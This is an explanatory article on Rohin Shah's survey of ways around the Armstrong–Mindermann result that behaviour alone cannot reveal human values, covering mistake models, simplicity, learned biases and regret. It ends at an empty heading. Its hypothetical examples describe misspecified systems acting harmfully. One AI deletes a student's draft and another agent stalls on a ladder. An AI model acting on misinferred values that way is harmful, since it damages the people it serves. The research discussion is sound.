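# Rohin Shah on ways around the impossibility result for learning human values

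## Why must an AI that infers human values also model human mistakes?

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which a system works out what people want from evidence about them, instead of pursuing a goal that programmers wrote by hand. Its most demanding form, ambitious value learning, aims to infer from human behaviour a utility function that would be safe for a far more capable AI to maximise. A utility function scores outcomes by how good they are. Machine-learning researchers more often speak of a reward function, which scores states and actions, but the two terms are interchangeable here.

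In November 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Future directions for ambitious value learning* on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems safe. The post is a short survey that mostly points to other people's work. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved that even a complete record of a person's behaviour is not enough to determine what the person wants. Shah collected assumptions and workarounds that might make value learning possible despite this result, but declined to comment on how feasible any of them were.

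The post is the last of six in the first part of *Value Learning*, a sequence that Shah put together partly from other people's essays. In a comment under the opening post, *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah said the sequence would argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and "probably not what we should be ...". Shah still grants the approach unlimited computing power and data. Researchers may put a person into any simulated situation, with false memories of their life so far, and record what the person does. Such a record would amount to the person's policy, a complete description of what an agent does in every situation. Any remaining difficulty therefore does not come from a lack of observations.

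### Copying people is not enough

The simplest thing an AI could do with a person's policy is copy it. In imitation learning, engineers train a system to reproduce the action recorded in each situation, without assuming that the action was a good one. A perfect copy might work faster than the person, but it would make the same choices, including the mistakes.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. A system that has the reward function can search for its own ways of scoring well, including in situations the demonstrations never covered. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. Google Maps researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the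 resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Shah argues that an AI can do better than the people it learns from only if it departs from their behaviour in the right places, so it must know which of their acts served their values and which were mistakes. A "mistake model" is Shah's term for an account of how behaviour departs from what would best serve the person's values. With such a model, the AI could infer the person's utility function, discard the mistakes and maximise that function.

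Settling for human-level performance might avoid the problem, but Shah predicts in a parenthesis that if safe methods stop at the human level, economic incentives will probably lead people to use unsafe methods that go further. Shah offers no evidence for this forecast, but chess illustrates the incentive. The reward in chess is known in advance (a win, a draw or a loss), and Rawat and Rust recount that programs trained by playing against themselves overtook both the best humans and the best earlier programs. Anyone who wants to win would choose such a program over one that copies grandmasters.

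Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the core of this argument before the sequence, in his 2015 post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which Shah reposted as the sequence's second post. Christiano sets aside every practical difficulty by assuming unlimited computation and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers it wide open.

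A perfectly accurate model of a human would only let an AI mimic that human, so the usual machine learning standard, that a more accurate model is better, doesn't help here. Inverse reinforcement learning can improve on mimicry only through its model of human error, which also implicitly determines which parts of human behaviour the AI should keep. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," Christiano writes. Yet the error models in use were crude, and mostly added random noise to otherwise sensible choices. Christiano doubts that describing human imperfection is any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole, and suspects that the question may not be well defined. A principled account of what the brain optimises would most likely give something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by human values.

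Christiano grants that the crude models work in narrow domains, where people act roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. The Google Maps result fits this example well. The models are less suited to tasks like designing a city or running a company.

The values an AI infers from a person's behavior depend heavily on how it models human mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this kind of underestimate the planning fallacy. Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions with higher probability, so their mistakes are random rather than systematic. An AI that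 assumes this cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

A system with the wrong bias built in can do worse. If it attributes the late nights to the student overvaluing short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. It might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. An AI that knew about the planning fallacy would tell the student to start earlier.

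### The person who always picks tea

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an AI cannot learn a person's mistakes and values together from the same behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by two parts, a reward function, R, and a planner, *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limits. Observers see only the policy that the two produce together, π = p(R). A pair of planner and reward function that yields the observed policy is a decomposition of it, and inferring someone's values means finding the right decomposition.

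Suppose an AI has watched a person long enough to be certain that they always choose tea over coffee, and it now has to serve them a drink. At least three combinations of values and decision process would explain the person's choices.

| Planner | Reward function | The person picks | An AI that maximises this reward serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Tea | Tea |
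| Takes the action with the lowest reward | Tea −1, coffee 0 | Tea | Coffee |
| Ignores the reward and takes tea | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Tea | Either one |

Three explanations fit a person who always picks tea over another drink. The person may like tea and maximise reward, dislike tea and minimise reward, or care about neither drink and pick tea by reflex, regardless of reward. All three explanations predict the same choices, so observing more choices can't show which is correct.

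The general proof also uses the planner that ignores reward. That planner returns "tea" for any reward function, so its prediction stays correct even when it is paired with a reward of 1 for coffee or for cold water. Likewise, for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, namely the one that outputs the policy whatever reward it receives. This is the substance of Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1, whose proof they call trivial. It means that a policy alone does not constrain the reward function.

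Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the person's ranking of outcomes, so it is harmless. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments removes other ambiguities. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe persists because the agent may not be optimal, and an agent that minimises its reward can keep doing so in every new environment.

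They connect the impossibility result to David Hume's point that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. In statistical terms, calculating a policy's probability under a given reward function requires averaging over planners, weighted by each planner's prior probability. Without those priors, the policy's probability is undefined, and observing behaviour cannot provide the priors.

If the AI has to act anyway, we can measure how badly it does by its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy it could have followed. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had proved a bound on regret in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Their bound covers an AI whose reward signal may be wrong in any way, like a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to an AI that learns from biased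 human behaviour instead of a faulty signal. Whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function that remains possible is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

To prove the bound, suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and define the reverse of a reward function R as 1 − R. Over t steps, a policy that collects a total of G under R collects t − G under the reverse. If M and m are the most and the least that any policy can collect under R, the best possible total under the reverse is t − m. The policy therefore falls short of the best possible total by M − G under R, and by (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the reverse. These two shortfalls add up to M − m, so at least one of them must be at least half of M − m. Choosing the R for which M − m is greatest gives the bound.

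In the drinks example, suppose the preferred drink scores 1 and the other scores 0. An AI that serves tea loses nothing if the person likes tea and loses the full point if the person is a minimiser. Tossing a coin gives an expected loss of one half in both cases, and no policy has a lower expected loss in the worst case. This doesn't mean the person is likely to be a minimiser. Almost everyone would bet heavily that the person likes tea, but they would be relying on something other than the record of choices.

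Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example that may seem less contrived than the minimiser, because several readings of it are plausible. An agent keeps pressing one button until someone outside operates a switch, then keeps pressing another. Operating the switch again sends it back to the first button. That is its entire program. Perhaps the agent wants the first button pressed and the switch overrides that desire, like forced brain surgery. Perhaps it wanted to press the second button all along and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it enjoys. Knowing everything about how the agent works does not settle what it values.

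### Why simplicity does not settle it

Results like this, which specialists call "no free lunch" theorems, are common and usually harmless. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, but scientists can choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not help rule out the theory that people minimise their own rewards. A referee for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, considered this its main contribution and saw little new in the bound, given what Everitt and colleagues had already proved.

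Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Suppose we have the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits a person's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function gives us the policy and takes about one line of code. We can then build each of the degenerate pairs in the table from the policy with a few more lines. For the maximiser, we write a reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the highest score. For the minimiser, we flip the signs. For the planner that ignores reward, we wrap the policy in a function that never looks at its input. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant more complex than the simplest pair, however complicated the person is.

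Reversing the person's values is even simpler. We can start with the decomposition we would endorse on reflection, which contains all the person's real values and biases. We then negate the reward function and change the planner so that it first negates any reward function it receives, then works as before. The two negations cancel, so the behaviour is the same, but the AI now has the exact opposite of the person's values.

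A strict preference for short programs would count the few bits that two minus signs can add. But a routine that finds the smallest number in a list is as short as one that finds the largest, so whether the person or the person's reversal has the shorter program depends on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with anyone's values.

The theorem also depends on the choice of language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct decomposition and every other pair takes a million lines. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the few operations above (apply a planner to a reward function, flip the signs, wrap a policy) add at most a small constant to a program's length. For such a language, they prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length and that the reversed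 pair is about as long as the correct one. Nobody has a general account of what makes a language reasonable, but these operations are so simple that it is hard to picture a practical language in which they would take long programs.

Other notions of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that it remains when running time is counted along with program length. Capping only the planner's complexity does not help, because the maximiser and the minimiser have very simple planners. Capping only the reward function's complexity does not help either, because a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That rules out the three pairs in the table but allows hybrids, which ignore reward in half of all situations and maximise an artificial reward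 in the other half.

In a note to Armstrong's post, Shah was more careful about what this implies for engineering. The proof concerns Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every form of regularisation, the penalties engineers use to steer a learning system towards simpler models. Shah took the proof as suggestive evidence that other forms would fail too.

Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger, unproven claim (their Conjecture 9) that the decomposition we would endorse is much more complex than the simplest ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers over the right one. They point to the detail that an endorsed decomposition would have to contain. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A decomposition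 that captures this bias has to include its size for every product and every person, while the maximiser in the table has no biases to record.

That argument is not enough on its own, because a long program can still be the shortest one that produces a complicated output, and human behaviour is complicated. If brains generate behaviour by running something like a planner on something like a set of values, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain exactly those parts. The argument therefore needs the endorsed decomposition to contain information that the behaviour lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann try to show that it does by pointing to how people's judgements of rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same acts differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing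 an argument. Choosing one decomposition would then mean choosing among judges, and the record of behaviour does not determine which judge to choose. Finally, they argue that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour and have not found one, which they call indicative but not proof.

This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. The NIPS referee at first called the corresponding assumption in the submitted version strong and unjustified, then found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score. Much of the result still holds even if the conjecture is false. The endorsed decomposition would then be among the simplest, but its own reversal and the planner that ignores reward would be equally simple, so an AI guided by simplicity would still have no reason to serve tea rather than coffee.

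A commenter on Armstrong's post thought the difficulty was overblown. If someone picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich when they could just as easily have hurt themselves, the commenter argued, that is enough reason to reject the reversed values, and we can make many other natural assumptions. Armstrong agreed that any particular wrong reward function is easy to exclude. But he replied that many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that adding examples until only the right one is left amounts to writing it by hand. They never agreed on how much a few obvious constraints would achieve, but they did agree that some constraints have to come from outside the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

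Later work has kept to that starting point. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the result and concludes that methods which use behaviour alone must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines how much such assumptions let us infer about an agent that is still learning to act well. If we assume only that the agent's average shortfall shrinks towards zero with experience, then in general we can recover only its preferred action in each situation. For example, we could learn that it prefers tea, but not by how much, or whether it prefers water to coffee. If we assume that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, its rarer choices give us enough information to bound the error in the whole reward function. The paper adds that this assumption does not respect the bounded rationality of real people, since it requires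 the agent to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

Shah's post describes several ways around the impossibility result. Researchers could make assumptions about the mistake model, look at the structure of the planner inside the brain, or assume some relation between behaviour and preferences. They could also have the AI optimise a slightly wrong utility function less hard, or try other schemes, such as asking people how they want to live while they work out their values. Shah lists keeping the AI uncertain over utility functions as related work and does not regard it as a solution.

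## Can the model of human mistakes be assumed, or learned from behaviour?

The first group of proposals in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* narrows the model of human mistakes. Once an AI rules out planners that minimise reward or ignore it, behaviour becomes evidence about values again. The narrower model may be wrong, but Shah accepts that risk, hoping that a small error will still lead to a good outcome. Researchers can either specify a bias that psychologists have documented or let the AI learn the biases from behaviour under looser assumptions.

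### Writing a known bias into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes a model of human mistakes. Its main example is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. With *k* = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, so the same person plans to wait for the $110, then switches to the $100 when day 30 comes.

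Suppose such a person would rather eat at a vegetarian café, but the shortest way there passes a doughnut shop. A "naive" planner takes the short route without foreseeing that they will give in at the shop, while a "sophisticated" planner foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Evans and colleagues wrote both kinds of planner as short computer programs and used Bayes' rule to infer the preferences, beliefs, impatience and random noise that would best explain an observed path.

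In one test, an agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. Under a model without time inconsistency, the agent prefers doughnuts and the café trip is noise. The model with hyperbolic discounting gave a 59 percent probability that the agent prefers the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same three paths to 50 people, and 54 percent of them said the agent preferred the café. The reported margin of error was seven points either way, which includes an even split, so the test doesn't establish that most people would infer a preference for the café. It does show that many people consider more than which option someone chose most often. In a separate experiment, 120 people gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

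Shah's post describes this method as one for when the mistake model is known exactly. The method is a little more flexible, because it also infers whether the agent discounts at all, and how steeply. But the researchers restricted the candidate models to agents that pursue what they like, apart from the listed flaws. This rules out a person who hates tea but always picks it.

The main objection is that the true explanation may not be among the candidates, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans (2017) discuss it in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, a post that Shah included in the *Value Learning* sequence. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last one. After six days, a model that allows only random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When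 she does it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the model now treats all her behaviour as noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

Adding hyperbolic discounting to the model fixes that error, but people have too many other quirks to list them all. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an AI that assumes people know everything relevant may infer that they enjoy walking. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the AI may infer that they like resetting it.

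Normally a researcher would compare models and keep the one that predicts best. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this can select the wrong values. Suppose someone does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a few small errors about how the person's plan works would bring it below 99 percent, and the researcher would then keep the model that is wrong about the person's values.

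When reposting the essay, Shah noted that some of its worries are practical and would disappear if the AI had a person's entire policy. The problem posed by Bob, a long-term smoker, would remain. Bob would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of imagined situations, so even unlimited data of this kind would not refute it.

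### Learning the bias from behaviour

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether the model could be learned from behaviour. Shah's post cites this work under an earlier title, *Inferring Reward Functions from Demonstrators with Unknown Biases*. They replaced the hand-written planner with a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. The network imitates value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each location from its reward and the values of its neighbours. The network's adjustable weights let it learn biased versions of this calculation.

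Researchers can fix the rewards and adjust the network until it reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, so that it models how the demonstrator plans. Or they can fix the network and adjust the rewards until the network's output matches the demonstrator's behaviour, which gives an estimate of what the demonstrator wants.

The approach assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Without this, the planner could follow a different arbitrary rule on every map. Shah and colleagues call the assumption strong, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It is also not enough, because a consistent minimiser would satisfy it too. They therefore tried two further assumptions, one at a time:

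- The AI knows the demonstrator's rewards in some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, then uses that planner to infer the rewards in the others.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The AI first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusts planner and rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

Shah and colleagues used twelve simulated demonstrators. Six had no noise: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same but with Boltzmann noise. They all moved around random 14 by 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Every method received 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with their rewards, and the AI had to infer the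 rewards for the other 1,000. Shah and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs.

They scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it had inferred and measuring how much of the possible true reward the resulting plan earned. The last two columns below are averages of their scores for the individual demonstrators.

| Method | All twelve | Six without noise | Six with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
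| Network, assumes an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns both from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learns both without that start | 2.6% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assumes a near-optimal demonstrator | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

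On average, both successful forms of learning beat both fixed assumptions, but the breakdown is weaker evidence that they learned much about bias. Without known rewards, learning did about as well as the better fixed assumption in each half of the table. Its main advantage was that nobody had to say in advance whether the demonstrator was noisy. The clearest gain on systematic bias came with known rewards, where the score for the two noisy hyperbolic discounters was about 99 percent, against 75 to 77 percent under the assumption of Boltzmann-rationality. With real people, someone would have to supply those rewards.

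The network that learned both the planner and the rewards without a near-optimal start earned almost no reward, yet it predicted behaviour best. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards in place and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's next actions. This network was the most accurate for all twelve demonstrators. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 percent of actions, while the exact planner predicted 25.7 percent but earned 98.1 percent of the possible reward. This is the impossibility result in practice, since the network found a planner and rewards that together reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards were useless once separated from that planner.

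Shah and colleagues concluded that planning with an approximate network lowers performance far more than learning a bias improves it. Their evidence is the optimal demonstrator, on which the exact planner scored 98.1 percent, compared with 86.9 percent for learning from known rewards and 88.5 percent for joint learning. But the exact planner was built for that demonstrator. It also did better on the biased demonstrators without noise, which supports the conclusion. With Boltzmann noise, its score could fall as low as 8.7 percent, and its average over all twelve demonstrators was well below that of either learning method. Approximate planning does lower scores, but in this experiment a wrong assumption about noise often lowered them more. A fair test would give the exact planner the right mistake model for each demonstrator, which the experiment didn't do.

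### How accurate does the mistake model have to be?

If every mistake model is somewhat wrong, it matters a lot whether small errors in the model lead to small errors in the inferred values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this without a neural network, so that approximate planning would not distort the results. They simulated eight types of departure from perfect planning, such as optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness, and calculated exactly what an AI should infer from the behaviour.

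Treating a systematically biased person as Boltzmann-rational, which assumes their mistakes are random, could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the AI's initial guess. But in many cases the AI did much better than that if it assumed the right type of bias, even when it was wrong about the strength. It could even confuse two kinds of short-sightedness, one that discounts the future steeply and one that ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and still do better than if it assumed random mistakes.

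Chan and colleagues also found that bias can make people's values easier to infer. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed, so the merge revealed almost nothing about what they valued. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved to overtake only if they valued speed enough. Watching that driver removed about half of the AI's uncertainty about the reward. The AI benefits only if it has an accurate model of the driver's short-sightedness.

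These simulations covered a limited set of biases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan looked for general guarantees in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They first proved that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, a mistake model can be arbitrarily close to the person's true behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

Their construction changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions the AI happens to record. Suppose a person with one unusual set of values is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within some tiny interval. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour. But if the recorded action falls inside it, that action is overwhelming evidence for the unusual values, and an AI with the slightly wrong model misses that evidence.

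Hong and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice, and they prove a more hopeful result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, increasing the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the average error in the model of behaviour, so improving the model lowers this limit. They give a simple navigation task that violates the condition. They also assume that a correct mistake model would identify a single reward function, which sets the impossibility result aside.

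In the same study, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the AI had to infer where the pad was. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate them, then tried a series of models of the players' mistakes, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to that imitation. The closer the model was to the human policy, the smaller the error in the inferred location, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the series was certain to end at the correct model, and researchers who start from a theory of human psychology can't be sure of reaching one.

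Other theoretical work is less reassuring. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that people are much more complex than any of the standard behavioural models, including optimality and Boltzmann-rationality. Their analysis suggests that even a mildly misspecified model can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

Some environments greatly amplify small errors in the reward, so an AI that maximises a slightly wrong reward can lose a lot. For this reason, Hong and colleagues measured the error in the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a simple environment with this property. An agent waits in a common state with reward 0, passes through an intermediate state with reward −1, reaches a goal with reward *M*, and returns to the common state.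 It can also stay in the intermediate state, where it receives −1 per step.

Suppose *M* is 100 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the AI has learned the right reward everywhere except in the intermediate state, which it scores at +5 instead of −1 because people value getting there. By its own scoring, a full cycle earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. This error, equal to 6 percent of the goal's value, is enough to make the AI stay there forever, so the person loses 1 per step, the worst average any policy can produce.

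Marklund and colleagues show how an AI could learn such a reward from someone who makes no mistakes. People often choose something because of what it leads to, as when they eat vegetables for their health. If an AI assumes that the choice reflects only the immediate reward, it mistakes the means for an end. The same confusion occurs in the example of 99 days of boring work. Modelling the person's biases would not remove it, because the AI also needs the right account of what a choice expresses.

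The theorem covers only this small environment, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real settings. But a similar error has occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe an agent that learned its reward from people's choices between clips of the game. Players must climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. Van Roy suggests using people's choices to learn both the immediate reward and the value they expect later. This addresses this particular error by assuming a richer model of how people choose.

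### Recent attempts to detect bias

Recent work has looked for other ways to tell a biased person from an unbiased one. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who sees which options a user picks but not how they turn out. Suppose an option succeeds 40 percent of the time and the user mistakes half of the failures for successes. The user then perceives a success rate of 70 percent and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70 percent of the time, so the observer can't tell the two users apart, however long the observation lasts.

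Biechy and colleagues prove that an intervention can help detect confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe. The observer makes a favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user eventually gives it up, while a user with a strong enough prior belief explains the failures away and carries on. The proof compares two planners that researchers have specified in advance, both of which pursue success. Someone who picked the option by reflex would also carry on, so the test can't replace the assumption that people pursue what they value. The test also requires deliberately making people fail.

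*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model's knowledge of human biases. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an AI learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual method assumes that everyone is equally reliable. Horter and colleagues ask a language model how likely each choice is to reflect a bias, and give less weight to choices that are more likely to be biased. At full weight, the method predicts that people will prefer an answer that scores 2 points higher than another 88 percent of the time. At a tenth of the weight, it predicts 55 percent, so the choice is only weak evidence about the reward.

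In their tests, models trained this way were less likely to prefer biased answers, even when three quarters of the training labels were biased. But for some types of bias the language model's judgements pointed in the wrong direction, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples per type to detect and reverse this. The training labels were also simulated, and the questions had known answers or a ready-made measure of bias, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check what a person should want from life.

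Tests on real behaviour remain rare. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) infers from a driver's actions which objects the driver tends to notice or miss. It uses real traffic scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, but simulated drivers.

Chan and colleagues explain that simulation is so common because researchers can't check whether an AI has inferred a person's values correctly unless they already know those values. They could ask the person, but the answer may be biased too, and interpreting it requires another model of human mistakes. In the Lunar Lander study, the experimenters avoided this difficulty by telling people where to land, so the study measured how well an AI could recover an assigned goal.

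## Can assumptions about values, or knowledge of the mind, single out what people want?

The impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah finds this perplexing, because people seem to tell rational from anti-rational behaviour easily. For example, anyone who watches a person always pick tea will conclude that the person likes tea. Shah suggests that people may have built-in priors that link behaviour to preferences, and that engineers could give the same priors to an AI.

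A commenter doubted that people have this ability. Suppose one business owner wants profit, and another wants losses but always does the opposite of what would bring them. The commenter couldn't tell which was which. Shah replied that the story would be hard to believe, given a strong prior that people pursue what they want. That prior excludes planners like the second owner's but leaves many others, and Shah was still unsure why people settle on one so readily. Perhaps they are born with the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise conclude that people must share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation.

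Another commenter thought that people simulate each other using similar brains, and noted that they have more trouble working out the goals of someone whose brain works unusually. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024) gives this idea some experimental support, reporting that AI agents with human-like representations of the world can learn human values such as ethics, honesty and fairness more safely. But the agents' rewards came from people's judgements of described actions, so the experiment suggests that similarity helps an AI predict what people approve of. It does not show which of those judgements are mistaken.

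Simulation would also explain why people often misjudge others. Shah mentions the typical mind fallacy, the tendency to assume that other people think as we do. An AI that copied human priors would also make this error.

Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions*, on regret, takes a different view of what makes such a judgement right. No observation can confirm or refute a normative assumption, so Armstrong treats it as part of the definition of a person's reward function and asks only whether people would accept that definition. As a commenter pointed out, this seems to presuppose that there are no moral facts for the assumption to match.

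In a follow-up, also titled *Normative assumptions* (2017), Armstrong looks at what people's shared assumptions contain. Shoppers offer more for a product after hearing an irrelevant high number, which almost everyone regards as a bias. Armstrong expects that they would also pay more to a vendor who complimented them than to one who insulted them, and finds it harder to call that a mistake. If the exchange were broadcast to the world, paying the rude vendor less would seem perfectly rational. Both influences could change the price by the same amount, but people have views about which influences a person may reasonably care about. A commenter noted that someone might simply enjoy being swayed by random numbers and pay extra for the pleasure, a possibility that the choices alone can't rule out.

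### Regret, lies and plain speech

Shah lists a few assumptions of this kind that researchers could write into an AI. One is that the feeling of regret is evidence of what a person wants. In Armstrong's example, someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. They can't affect which gift arrives, so their only choice is what to say.

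Let *a* be how much more the person values the sword than the iPhone. Let *x* be the reward for saying "happy" rather than "unhappy" after the sword, and *y* the same after the iPhone. A maximiser who talks this way must have *x* ≥ 0 and *y* ≤ 0, and a minimiser must have *x* ≤ 0 and *y* ≥ 0. Neither condition involves *a*, so we cannot tell from the behaviour which gift the person prefers. If we assume the expressed regret is sincere, then *a* ≥ 0, which rules out a secret preference for the iPhone.

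However, the minimiser still fits the evidence as someone who wants the sword, wants to lie about it and fails. Armstrong therefore lets the person act to improve their chance of getting the sword. If they try to get it and later say they wanted it, they look rational in both their actions and their speech. A planner that is rational about getting things but anti-rational about speech also fits, but is more complicated. Simplicity could not settle anything on its own, but it helps once regret has established which gift the person wants.

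This works only if regret is reliable, and it often isn't. A person may hide their disappointment from a beloved but formal relative. *Choice begets regret* argues that people with more options predictably feel more regret even when they are better off, so an AI that tried to minimise regret might take options away from them. A commenter on another post, *Deconfusing regret*, reports having stopped feeling regret altogether, but someone who feels no regret can still make mistakes. Armstrong acknowledges that regret depends on context in complicated ways, and that adding all the exceptions to the assumption would lose much of the benefit of simplicity.

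Another assumption is that lying about values resembles lying about facts. In *Using lying to detect human values* (2018), Armstrong argues that people have a model of their own values and reuse it to interpret others. Their values therefore feel like facts to them, and lying about values produces the same hesitations and grimaces as lying about facts. Engineers could train an AI to detect lies about facts, where they can check the truth, and then use it on statements about values. If the AI found no sign of deception in the person with the sword, that would count against the theory that the person is a failed liar.

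The method avoids relying on people to say which statements about values are lies, since they may lie about that too. But a lie detector would miss self-deception. As a commenter observed, many people sincerely believe they are kind or love animals while their behaviour shows otherwise.

Shah himself suggests that conclusions drawn from speech and from actions should mostly agree. If someone picks tea and says they like it, the theory that they hate tea conflicts with what they say. This requires taking speech roughly at face value, because a person who is anti-rational in everything could hate tea but both pick it and praise it, so that their words and actions agree on the wrong answer. The assumption also needs rules for cases where speech and actions really do conflict, such as when a friend refuses help but wants it. Shah knew of no work that resolved such conflicts, but was optimistic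 about the idea.

### When liking, wanting and approving disagree

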